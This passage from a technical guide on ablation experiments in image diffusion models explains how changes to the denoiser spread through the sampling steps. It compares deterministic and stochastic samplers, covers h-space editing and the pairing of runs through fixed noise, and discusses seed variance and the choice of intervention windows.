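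### When the gain formula fails

The gains along the unmodified path from 0.1 are 1.00, 2.38 and 0.46 for the three steps after the ablation. Their product is 1.10, so the predicted final change is about 0.16. The actual change was 1.98, twelve times the prediction.

The formula fails because it uses the slope at a single point. Before the last step, the unmodified state is at 0.154, where the denoiser's curve is flattening and the gain is below 1. The ablated state is at −0.212, and the steepest part of the curve lies between the two states. The difference between them therefore grows more than fivefold in that step, even though a very small change to the unmodified state would have shrunk. A gradient-based estimate of the unit's effect would make the same error.

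An ablation at the first step flips the sign of the output if it removes more than 0.125 from $D$, but not if it removes less. The unmodified state after that step is 0.0625, and without an ablation, a state never changes sign because both terms of the update have the sign of $x$. Researchers who test a weaker ablation could miss the flip.

The number of steps matters as well. Sarkar calculates how much a very small change at the midpoint grows if the sampler takes infinitely many steps. From noise level 1 down to $\sigma$, the factor in this example is

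$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right]\right)$$

which is about 450 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The four-step sampler multiplies the same change by only 2.5 over that range. A factor of 450 applies only while the change is tiny, since the two possible outputs are just 2 apart.

Data with some spread would also limit the growth. For two clusters centred at ±3, each with a standard deviation of 1, Sarkar's formula gives a total growth factor of about 18.

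### From two numbers to images

An image has many pixels, so the gain becomes a matrix. If $J_D$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser, one step multiplies a change by

$$r\,I + (1-r)\,J_D$$

*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) finds the same two parts when sampling is continuous. One shrinks every change equally, and the other enlarges changes in directions the denoiser responds to strongly.

For a dataset of two images, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the ideal denoiser is $\mu \tanh(\mu^\top x/\sigma^2)$, which depends only on the position of $x$ along the line through the two images. A change perpendicular to this line does not affect the prediction, so the later steps always repair it. Only a change along the line can switch the output from one image to the other. Amplification becomes possible when the noise level $\sigma$ falls below the length of $\mu$, which is half the distance between the images.

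A real dataset has many such divisions. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes them as a decision tree in which each branching point separates two sets of data points. If the distance rule also holds for real datasets, widely separated groups of images should divide early, at high noise, and similar images later. Experiments are needed to determine when the concepts in a real image settle.

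Real images also vary continuously, and an ideal denoiser doesn't remove every change along such a direction. Suppose brightness has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. The ideal denoiser's slope is then $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and with many small steps, a change made at noise level $\sigma$ has a retention of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

For $s = 1$, this is 0.45 at a noise level of 2 and 0.89 at 0.5. The finished image is a little darker or brighter. Both versions are plausible, so the denoiser does not favor the original. The nearly complete repair in the two-number example is therefore an extreme case.

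### Evidence from trained models

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same +1 and −1 data with a stochastic sampler. After an early fluctuation, the sample returns towards the centre. Fluctuations near a critical time grow, and after a late one the sample returns towards the nearest data point. The noise added around the critical time almost entirely determines whether the sample ends at +1 or −1.

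A deterministic sampler adds no later noise that could change the choice, so a change at the first step can still decide it, as the run from 0.1 shows. A stochastic sampler has another means of repair, because fresh noise can also correct errors.

Raya and Ambrogioni then tested trained image models by starting generation late, giving each network pure noise at a step where it would normally receive a partly formed image. On all the datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, moving the start later barely changed image quality up to a certain point, then sharply reduced it. The networks could evidently tolerate a large mismatch in their input at high noise. But the test measured quality over whole sets of images, and an ablation could turn one good image into another without lowering that quality.

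In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about how changes spread. They perturbed the sampling of pretrained models at different stages and spatial frequencies. They kept the perturbations equally strong, as measured by how easily the perturbed sampling paths could be told from normal ones. The effects on the output still differed by stage and frequency.

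Their theory also covers changes at several steps, such as an ablation over a long intervention window. Suppose two small changes, made at different steps, would alter the finished image by $a$ and $b$ on their own. Together they alter it by about $a + b$, and the squared size of that sum is

$$\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2\,a^\top b$$

The last term is positive if $a$ and $b$ mostly point the same way and negative if they oppose each other. With more steps, each pair of steps contributes such a term. In a Gaussian example, Guo and colleagues constructed a series of perturbations that cancelled completely, so the output distribution stayed the same no matter how strong the series was. Ablating a unit at more steps can therefore have a smaller effect than ablating it at fewer.

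They also tried to predict the errors that arise when a sampler saves computation by reusing old predictions. Following each error through the Jacobians of the later steps identified the most damaging intervals more reliably than measuring the error's size where it arose. However, the predicted amount of damage could be far off. This suggests that first-order gains are better for choosing which steps to test than for replacing the test.

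Learned denoisers can also amplify changes that an ideal one would repair. *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* (2026) demonstrates this for a dataset containing a single blank 8×8 image. The ideal denoiser returns that image whatever its input. The paper's small networks were accurate on ordinary sampling paths, but once the state had moved far enough from those paths, they repeatedly enlarged the deviation. The researchers designed them to do this, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, an ablation could push the state into regions where the network had little training.

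*Mitigating the Contractivity Trap in Diffusion ODEs via Stein Stabilization* (2026) reports that the updates of practical models can also enlarge errors locally.

### Cancellation within a single step

Later network runs can repair a change, but the sampler's arithmetic can also make the change look small at the step where it happens. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) identified this effect in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* while trying to edit images by changing the network's internal activations.

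The DDIM update subtracts the predicted noise in one term and adds part of it back in another. If an ablation changes the predicted noise by $\delta$, the two terms therefore change in opposite directions. With a deterministic sampler, the next state changes by

$$\delta x_{t-1} = \Bigg(\underbrace{-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}}_{\text{through the predicted clean image}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}}_{\text{through the noise added back}}\Bigg)\,\delta = b_t\,\delta$$

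The coefficient $b_t$ also weighted the later responses in the split between direct and total effects. Its size depends on how far the step moves.

| Step, from $\alpha_t$ to $\alpha_{t-1}$ | Through the predicted clean image | Through the noise added back | Remaining coefficient $b_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | −0.714 | +0.700 | −0.014 |
| 0.25 to 0.36 | −1.039 | +0.800 | −0.239 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | −0.949 | +0.316 | −0.632 |

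The two terms cancel almost completely between adjacent noise levels, but most of the change remains after a large step, like those of a few-step model.

Kwon and colleagues state as a theorem that shifting the predicted noise has a negligible effect on the next state when steps are small. Their proof assumes that each step adds very little noise, with the noise parameter $\beta_t$ no larger than about 0.001. They conclude that shifting the prediction at every step cannot edit the finished image. When they added random noise to the predictions in an experiment, the image looked identical to the original.

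### Why the theorem does not explain unchanged images

The calculation for a single step is correct, but the conclusion about the finished image does not follow from it. As Dooms (2026), in *Fractals made Practical*, writes it, the deterministic update is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The first term only rescales the state, so the network affects the sample only through $b_t$. Although this coefficient is small, the network's contributions add up over many steps to produce an image, and a consistent shift in its predictions can add up in the same way. If the coefficient were small enough to make such a shift irrelevant, the predictions themselves would be irrelevant too, and sampling would only rescale the starting noise.

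To find the sum, divide the state by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, as in the two-number example, and write the noise level as $\nu_t = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. The update then becomes

$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - (\nu_t - \nu_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Suppose something shifts the predicted noise by the same $\delta$ at every step, and the network does not otherwise respond. Each step changes the rescaled state by $-(\nu_t - \nu_{t-1})\,\delta$. When we add these changes, the intermediate noise levels cancel and only the first and last remain:

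$$\delta x_0 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\nu_t - \nu_{t-1})\,\delta = -\nu_T\,\delta$$

If sampling starts at $\alpha = 0.50$, the noise level is 1 and the total change to the image is $-\delta$. Fifty steps of 0.01 in $\alpha$ give the same total as a single step, although the first of them contributes only $-0.02\,\delta$. DDPM starts from almost pure noise, at a noise level of about 157, so a constant shift of $\delta = 0.01$ would move every pixel by about 1.6, when the full range from black to white is 2.

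If the finished image still looks the same, the network must have responded to the shifted states. In the two-number example, starting from $x = 2.0$, shifting the predicted noise by 0.15 at all four steps would lower the output by $2 \times 0.15 = 0.30$ if later predictions didn't respond. The output actually falls by only 0.0375, to 0.9625. That drop is exactly what the last step contributes, so the later predictions repaired the rest. Starting from 0.1, however, the same shift flips the output to about −1.04, so the response doesn't always repair the change.

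Kwon and colleagues added random noise, so their experiment doesn't test a constant shift. If they drew new noise at each step, the contributions would partly cancel, and their total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it. A denoiser also learns to remove random pixel noise. Ablating a unit could instead shift the prediction in a similar way at many steps, and later steps may not remove that shift.

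The formula also helps in choosing an intervention window. If an ablation shifts the predicted noise by a constant amount, its direct effect is proportional to the drop in noise level across the window. Samplers rarely lower the noise level by the same amount at each step, so ablating a unit in two different ten-step windows can have very different direct effects even if the unit does the same thing in both.

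### The asymmetric process and h-space

To avoid the cancellation, Kwon and colleagues changed the update. In their *asymmetric reverse process*, the edited prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ determines the predicted clean image, but the noise added back still comes from the unedited prediction $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

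In the step from 0.50 to 0.51, an edit of size $\delta$ now changes the next state by $-0.714\,\delta$ instead of $-0.014\,\delta$. The network has to run twice per step, once with the edit and once without.

Kwon and colleagues made their edits at the *bottleneck* of a U-Net, a network that compresses the image to a low resolution and then expands it again. The bottleneck is the most compressed layer. In their models, which generate 256×256-pixel images, it has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid. Unlike most layers in the expanding half, it receives no copies of earlier activations through skip connections. They call the space of its activations *h-space*.

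An edit adds a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck's activations. For the "smiling" edit, a small network was trained to produce vectors that moved the predicted clean image towards the text "smiling face". CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored the match. The original diffusion model stayed frozen.

A vector found for one face had the same effect on other faces. Doubling it strengthened the edit, reversing it produced the opposite expression, and adding two vectors combined their effects. Edits in the first six layers had hardly any visible effect, while edits well after the bottleneck caused severe artifacts.

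For ordinary edits such as a smile, Kwon and colleagues averaged the vectors over 20 images and all the edited steps, and got nearly the same result as with a separate vector for each step. They judged the similarity mostly by eye, and they also found that the vectors for single steps moved further from the average as denoising went on. *SharedSAE*, by contrast, found that the features most relevant to a concept change during denoising. Both results can hold if a fixed direction in the bottleneck still works while the individual features that best represent the concept change.

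### Scaling the edit instead

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, showed that h-space edits work without the asymmetric process. They let each edit affect both terms of the ordinary update, which takes only one network run per step. They found that the asymmetric process makes edits stronger, but that adjusting the edit's scale in the ordinary process gives very similar images.

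The algebra supports them. An edit to the predicted noise changes the rescaled state by $-\nu_t\,\delta$ in the asymmetric process and by $-(\nu_t-\nu_{t-1})\,\delta$ in the ordinary one. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\nu_t}{\nu_t - \nu_{t-1}} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is again the new noise level divided by the old. The asymmetric process therefore multiplies the edit's immediate effect by about 50 in the step from 0.50 to 0.51, but by only 1.5 in the step from 0.50 to 0.90. If the researcher multiplied the change in the predicted noise by this factor at each step, the ordinary process would give exactly the same next state.

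The match is only approximate for an edit at the bottleneck. The layers after the bottleneck are nonlinear, so doubling the edit may not double the change in the prediction. The correct factor also varies from step to step, whereas Haas and colleagues adjusted the overall scale. They compared the results by eye and did not report how closely the images matched.

The factor also explains an adjustment in the original method. Kwon and colleagues trained their edits with 40 steps but usually generated images with 1,000, so they multiplied the edit by 40/1,000 to keep its overall strength the same. In the asymmetric process, an edit has nearly its full effect at every step, so more steps make it stronger. In the ordinary process, the direct effect of a fixed shift depends only on the noise levels at the start and end of the window, so the shift needs no such correction.

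Haas and colleagues also measured how their edits changed the finished images. They edited 100 random faces, repeated the experiment ten times, and scored each attribute with CLIP. The direction for age changed the age score by 0.74, and the direction for smiling changed the smile score by 0.26. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32 but the age score by 0.68, presumably because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. After they subtracted the part of the glasses direction that overlapped with the other attributes, it changed the age score by 0.13 and the glasses score by 0.38.

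In another test, they swapped the bottleneck activations of two images at every step while keeping the starting noise and all later noise fixed. High-level properties such as gender moved from one image to the other, but the backgrounds stayed. The swap therefore still had an effect despite the cancellation within each step and the later repair.

However, most of these experiments used the stochastic DDPM setting, while the theorem's cancellation is for the deterministic sampler. The DDPM update adds back less of the predicted noise and makes up the difference with fresh noise. For the step from 0.50 to 0.51, the remaining coefficient is −0.028, about twice the deterministic value. The cancellation in the ordinary process is therefore still strong, but somewhat weaker than the theorem suggests.

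Later work used different methods. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to find directions without labels. They kept the asymmetric process for the first part of sampling and used the ordinary update for the rest. Strong edits may help in this training, because a second network has to recognise from the finished images which direction the system applied.

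An ablation experiment is instead meant to measure what the unit does in normal generation, so the sampler has to use the ablated prediction to compute both the predicted clean image and the noise to add back. In the asymmetric process, the unit would be off for the first computation and on for the second, which never happens when the model runs normally. The immediate effect would also be too large by a factor that changes with every step, so the researcher could not compare early and late ablations fairly.

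## Choosing the sampler and fixing the noise

The same ablation can have a large effect under a deterministic sampler and a small one under a stochastic sampler, or the reverse. *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that every stochastic sampler has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution of states at each noise level. But this equivalence assumes that the network's predictions are accurate. When an ablation alters a prediction, the change affects the two samplers differently.

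### How fresh noise changes the effect

As before, divide the state by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, let $D$ be the predicted clean image, and let $r$ be the new noise level divided by the old. One step of each sampler is then

$$\text{deterministic:}\quad x' = r\,x + (1-r)\,D$$

$$\text{DDPM:}\quad x' = r^2 x + (1-r^2)\,D + \sigma'\sqrt{1-r^2}\;z$$

where $\sigma'$ is the new noise level and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. If the step halves the noise level, the deterministic sampler keeps half of the old state and DDPM keeps a quarter. A change from an earlier step therefore fades faster under DDPM, unless the network's later predictions reproduce it. But a change to the current prediction has a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

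These two differences pull in opposite directions, and the timing of the ablation decides which one wins. Take the earlier example in which brightness has a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation 1 and an ideal denoiser. With many small steps, a change made at noise level $\sigma$ has a retention of $R = 1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ under the deterministic sampler. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the fresh noise relative to DDPM, so $\kappa = 0$ is deterministic and $\kappa = 1$ is DDPM. The immediate effect is then $1+\kappa$ times as large, but retention falls to $R^{1+\kappa}$. Relative to the immediate effect under the deterministic sampler, the terminal effect is

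$$(1+\kappa)\,R^{\,1+\kappa}$$

| Noise level at the ablation | Deterministic ($\kappa = 0$) | DDPM ($\kappa = 1$) | More noise ($\kappa = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (earlier) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (later) | 0.89 | 1.60 | 2.86 |

Suppose the unit contributes the same amount to the prediction at both noise levels, and both steps lower the noise by the same small proportion. The later ablation then has 2 times the effect of the earlier one under the deterministic sampler, 4 times under DDPM and 32 times with $\kappa = 4$. A plot of the unit's effect against the denoising step would therefore partly reflect the sampler's noise setting.

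In *Exploring the Optimal Choice for Generative Processes in Diffusion Models*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of this pattern. They added an error to the network's prediction at a single moment, which closely resembles a one-step ablation. If the error came well before the end, its effect on the distribution of finished images shrank exponentially as the fresh noise increased. The deterministic sampler did better for an error at the very end, because almost no time remained to suppress it. *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports that stochastic sampling has the same weakness near the end in models that denoise discrete symbols instead of pixels.

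The proof by Cao and colleagues covers small errors and data with a single peak. Real images form many clusters, and near a boundary between clusters fresh noise may not help. DDPM can amplify a change there even more than the deterministic sampler does. If the denoiser's slope near the boundary is $S$, a DDPM step multiplies a small difference between two runs with the same noise by $r^2 + (1-r^2)S$. For $r = 0.5$ and $S = 4$ this is 3.25, compared with 2.5 for the deterministic step.

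### Correcting old errors and adding new ones

Researchers have mostly compared samplers by image quality, but the mechanisms that make samplers differ in quality also affect the result of an ablation. Karras and colleagues describe a stochastic sampler as the deterministic one plus Langevin diffusion, which replaces some of the existing noise with new noise. This pushes the state towards what is typical at the current noise level, which corrects errors from earlier steps.

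Karras and colleagues found that replacing too much of the noise during sampling gradually removed detail from the images, with every dataset and trained network they tried. They suspect that trained denoisers remove slightly too much noise each time. When they trained a better network on CIFAR-10, any fresh noise made the results worse, but some still helped on the more varied ImageNet images. A stochastic sampler therefore adds errors of its own, and how much it helps depends on the model.

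Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, analysed this trade-off and designed a sampler around it. Restart runs the deterministic sampler down to a low noise level $t_{\min}$, adds enough noise in one go to return to a higher level $t_{\max}$, and denoises deterministically again. It repeats this loop $K$ times. The distance between the generated and true distributions at $t_{\min}$ is then at most

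$$\underbrace{B\,(1-\lambda)^K\,\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{old error}} + \underbrace{(K+1)\;O(\delta + \epsilon)\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})}_{\text{new error}}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions when the state first reaches $t_{\max}$, so it measures the error already present. $B$ limits the size of the states, $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $\delta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the network's error. Each loop multiplies the old error by $1-\lambda$ but adds new error. On CIFAR-10, image quality first improved and then worsened as Xu and colleagues added loops. With a strong network, Restart reached an FID of 1.90, against 1.97 for a deterministic sampler and 2.27 for the stochastic sampler of Karras and colleagues.

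If the researcher ablates the unit before the sampler reaches $t_{\max}$, the resulting error is already in the sample when the loops begin, and every loop can reduce it. If the intervention window lies inside the loop, the sampler passes through those noise levels $K+1$ times with the unit ablated, once in the first descent and once in each loop.

In *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a sampler with a separate learned amount of fresh noise for each step. The learned noise helped most with very few network runs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, removing it raised FID from 30.89 to 37.23 with 4 runs, but only from 12.68 to 12.82 with 10. Wang and colleagues also warn that large steps combined with strong noise can amplify errors. Such a sampler makes ablations harder to compare across steps, because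 the strength of the correction also varies from step to step.

The theorems behind these samplers guarantee very little for images. Wang and colleagues give the contraction factor as

$$\lambda = 2\,Q\!\left(\frac{B}{2s}\right)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $a$, and $s^2$ is the difference between the squared noise levels at the two ends of the interval. One of the Restart settings for CIFAR-10 goes from 0.06 to 0.30, so $s$ is about 0.29. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with a typical size of about 0.5, which makes $B$ at least 55. The resulting $\lambda$ is smaller than $10^{-1000}$, so the guaranteed reduction is practically zero. The evidence that these samplers correct errors in images comes from the experiments.

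### Why repair is possible without fresh noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Blessing of Randomness*, proved two theorems that seem to rule out repair under a deterministic sampler. They studied image editing, where a user changes a partly denoised state and lets sampling continue. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of unedited states at time $t$ and $\tilde p_t$ the distribution of edited ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\tilde p_t$ from $p_t$, written $\mathrm{KL}_t$ below, measures how much the two differ and is 0 when they are identical. As sampling moves from a noisier time $t$ to a cleaner time $s$, the stochastic sampler (SDE) reduces it by

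$$\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_s = \int_s^t g(\tau)^2\,\mathrm{Fisher}_\tau\,d\tau$$

Under the deterministic sampler (ODE), it stays constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_s = 0$$

The function $g$ sets how fast the process adds noise. $\mathrm{Fisher}_\tau$ is the Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the two log-densities at time $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Fisher}_\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde p_\tau}\,\big\|\nabla \log \tilde p_\tau(x) - \nabla \log p_\tau(x)\big\|^2$$

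It is positive whenever the distributions differ, so the KL divergence always shrinks under the SDE.

The slope $\nabla \log p$ is called the *score*, and a diffusion network's noise prediction is a rescaled estimate of it. Nie and colleagues assume that the network gives the exact score and that the steps are infinitely small. In their proof, the network's terms cancel because both processes use the same network, whether or not its score is exact. The exact score makes $p_s$ match the distribution of real images, so moving closer to $p_s$ means moving closer to realistic images.

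The ODE theorem is consistent with the repair in the previous section because it concerns whole distributions. In the brightness example, suppose an ablation shifts every state by 1 at noise level 2. The states have a variance of 5, so the KL divergence is $1^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.1$. By the end of deterministic sampling, the shift has shrunk to 0.45, but the spread of the states has shrunk in the same proportion, from $\sqrt{5}$ to 1, so the divergence is still $0.45^2/2 = 0.1$. Under DDPM the spread also ends at 1, but the shift shrinks to 0.20 and the divergence to 0.02. Both samplers repair part of the change in brightness, but only DDPM brings the distributions closer together relative to their spread.

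Whether trajectories converge can also depend on the region. In the dataset of two numbers, the deterministic sampler pulls states together near +1 and −1 but spreads them apart around zero. The KL divergence also doesn't depend on which seed produced which image. If there were as many cats as dogs and an ablation turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the divergence could be zero even though every image had changed.

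For an ablation, the theorems apply only after the intervention window ends, because inside the window the two runs use different networks, one with the unit and one without it. If the researcher ablates the unit at every step, neither theorem applies.

Nie and colleagues also tested the samplers on filling in missing parts of photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The stochastic sampler gave better results with 25 steps than the deterministic one with 100. This kind of correction makes edited images look more natural, but in an ablation experiment it can remove the change that the researcher wants to measure.

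### Using the same noise in both runs

With any sampler, the unmodified and ablated runs should start from the same initial noise. If the sampler is stochastic, they should also use the same noise draws at every later step.

1. Draw the starting noise and one array of noise for each later step, and store each array under its step number.
2. Generate the unmodified image with these arrays.
3. Generate the ablated image with the same arrays. If this run restarts from a saved state at step 20, it must use the array for step 20. A random generator reset to its original seed would supply the noise for the first step instead.
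4. Keep the prompt, guidance strength, number of steps, batch size, numerical precision and graphics card the same.
5. As a check, run the ablation code but write the unit's original activation back. The image should be identical to the unmodified one, down to the last bit.

Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducible by Seed?* that the fourth step matters. They kept the prompt, seed and starting noise fixed and generated each image once alone and once in a batch of eight. Exact repeats of a run were bit-identical, but for most models every batched image differed from the one generated alone. The likely cause is that a graphics card adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding.

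The size of the difference depended on the model and the number format. Conde and colleagues measured it by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The text-to-image model SDXL scored about 0.97 in one 16-bit format. Qwen-Image-2.1 averaged 0.875 in another and fell to 0.268 for its worst image. In one case, it drew a scoreboard correctly when the image was generated alone but got the digits wrong when it was generated in a batch. HiDream-O1 gave identical images in a 16-bit format but averaged only 0.686 in an 8-bit one. A researcher who generated the unmodified images one at a time and the ablated images in batches could easily mistake a changed digit for an effect of the unit.

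Reusing the noise makes the finished image a fixed function of the prompt and the stored arrays. It doesn't make a stochastic sampler equivalent to a deterministic one, because each DDPM step still keeps only $r^2$ of the old state.

Giving both runs the same noise also differs from the setup in the Restart proof. Xu and colleagues choose the noise for two trajectories to make them as likely as possible to land on the same point, which usually requires different noise for each. Adding the same noise to both runs leaves the distance between them unchanged, so only the denoising that follows can bring them together. A paired ablation may therefore show less repair than we would expect from the proof.

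To study a real photograph, the researcher has to reconstruct the noise that would have produced it. Nie and colleagues describe a method for stochastic samplers that adds noise to the photograph in steps, records each state, and solves the update equation for the noise that leads from each recorded state back to the previous one. At a common guidance strength, rounding errors ruined the single-precision reconstruction, which scored 11.83 dB. Double precision raised the score to 24.28 dB, close to the 25.48 dB limit set by the model's image compression. The researcher would learn little about the photograph from an ablation that starts from the poor reconstruction.

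### What pairing gains

Let $Y$ be the outcome for an unmodified image, such as the fraction of pixels that show trees, and $Y'$ the outcome for the ablated image. Suppose both have standard deviation $s$ across seeds, and their correlation is $\rho$ when they share the same noise. The standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{paired: } \sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{unpaired: } \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

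where $n$ is the number of pairs, or the number of images in each arm if the arms use different seeds. With $s = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and a target standard error of 0.01, the paired design needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} = 80$$

seeds, and the unpaired design needs 800 in each arm. That is 160 images instead of 1,600. The saving depends entirely on the correlation. An ablation that rearranges the whole scene might leave a correlation of only 0.3, and the researcher would then need 560 pairs.

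With enough images, paired and unpaired designs give the same average causal effect, because the mean of $Y - Y'$ equals the mean of $Y$ minus the mean of $Y'$ whether or not the two share noise.

Pairing images generated from the same noise also gives an effect for each image, which separate seeds can't. Suppose an ablation lowers the average tree area by 10%. It might shrink the trees slightly in every image, or it might remove them completely from one image in ten. Only the paired differences can distinguish these cases. With a stochastic sampler, the effect on an image depends on all of its stored noise, so the same starting noise could give a different effect if the later draws were different.

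### How much results vary with the seed

Recent papers report that the seed can change what an image contains. In *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.0 produce good or poor images from the same prompt depending on the seed, with missing objects among the typical failures. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some starting noises lead to images that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others lead to images that don't, even under strong guidance.

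Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determinism of Randomness* that most small changes to the starting noise barely affect the meaning of the image, which is sensitive to changes in only a small set of directions. If an ablation early in sampling shifts the state along one of those directions, it could have a far larger effect than an equally strong shift in another direction.

Averaging over many prompts can hide variation between seeds, which may explain why *VisualPrompter* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. For both text-to-image models it tested, semantic accuracy hardly changed across five seeds, but each score was an average over more than a thousand prompts. If the score of a single image varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 1,000 independent prompts would have a standard deviation of only about 0.013. The result is reassuring for a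 benchmark of that size, but it doesn't carry over to an ablation study with a handful of prompts.

Some evidence also supports pairing. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that similar prompts produce images with similar poses, colours and composition when they share the starting noise. An ablated image probably resembles its unmodified partner in the same way, at least when the ablation is mild. But these studies changed seeds or prompts and didn't ablate units, so they don't supply a value for $\rho$, and the 0.9 in the calculation above is an assumption.

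A researcher can estimate the spread of the paired differences from a small pilot, but the pilot may miss rare, large effects. In the two-number example, about 4% of the starting points produced nearly all of the average effect. A pilot of 20 seeds would miss all of these starting points 44% of the time, and the researcher would then conclude that the effect was small and steady. With 100 seeds, the chance of missing them all falls to about 2%.

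Using more seeds also doesn't make up for having too few prompts. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) tested an image-generation method on 20 prompts with 50 seeds each. An ablation study with that design would have 1,000 prompt-seed combinations but only 20 independent prompts. To generalise to new prompts, the researcher should average the effect within each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

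### When to repeat the experiment with another sampler

To measure what a unit does in a particular product, the researcher should use that product's sampler and settings. Otherwise, a deterministic sampler is a sensible default because it has no later noise to store and no noise strength to choose.

A claim about the model itself also needs testing with at least one stochastic sampler. This matters most when the researcher compares early steps with late ones or ranks units that act at different times, because fresh noise changes the relative size of early and late effects. Current flow-matching models can be sampled this way too, and *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) describes how to add matched noise to their deterministic sampler while keeping the same distribution at each noise level. If the two samplers give different results, the researcher should report both, because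 an average wouldn't describe the unit's effect under either one.

Both samplers also need enough steps for a fair comparison. Cao and colleagues ran one CIFAR-10 network with different amounts of fresh noise:

| Steps | FID, deterministic | FID, same noise as the standard SDE | FID, four times the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.43 | 31.72 | 92.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.89 | 6.70 | 10.17 |
| 4,000 | 7.33 | 7.08 | 7.01 |

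At 100 steps, the samplers produce images of very different quality even without ablation, so a difference in the unit's effect between samplers could come from the coarse steps rather than the fresh noise. The researcher can check by doubling each sampler's number of steps and seeing whether the effect stays the same.

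## Choosing the denoising steps at which to intervene

A 50-step run has 1,275 windows of consecutive steps, and a researcher can practically test only a few of them for each unit. Experiments on when image content settles can narrow the choice, but these experiments measure different properties that are easy to confuse.

A concept is *readable* at a step if an observer can predict from the model's state or activations at that step how the concept will appear in the finished image. It is *changeable* if some intervention at that step can still alter how it appears. A unit *causes* the concept at that step if ablating the unit there alters how the concept appears. Evidence that a concept is readable or changeable can help researchers choose a range of steps to test, but they need to ablate the unit to learn what it does.

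With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished image, so every state contains, in principle, full information about every concept in that image. *From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on four image datasets, trained classifiers predicted the label or an attribute of the finished image better than chance from the starting noise alone, and more accurately from later states. But an intervention at the first step can still change the concept, because it can send the run towards a different image.

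### Reading the layout early

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied readability and changeability in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps, in three blocks at or near the U-Net's bottleneck. Each autoencoder represents the 1,280 activations at one image location using at most 20 of its 5,120 features.

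To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used other networks to detect and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active matched the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. They then used the named features to predict where the objects mentioned in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished images.

At the first step, predictions from the bottleneck reached an average IoU of about 0.26, although the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable. Two regions of equal size with this IoU share about 41% of their area, so the activations already indicated the rough layout. Accuracy rose by the middle step and then levelled off, and Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly final by then. The plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because the automatic outlines used for scoring were often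 less accurate than the last step's predictions, which limited the score.

### Moving objects and changing styles

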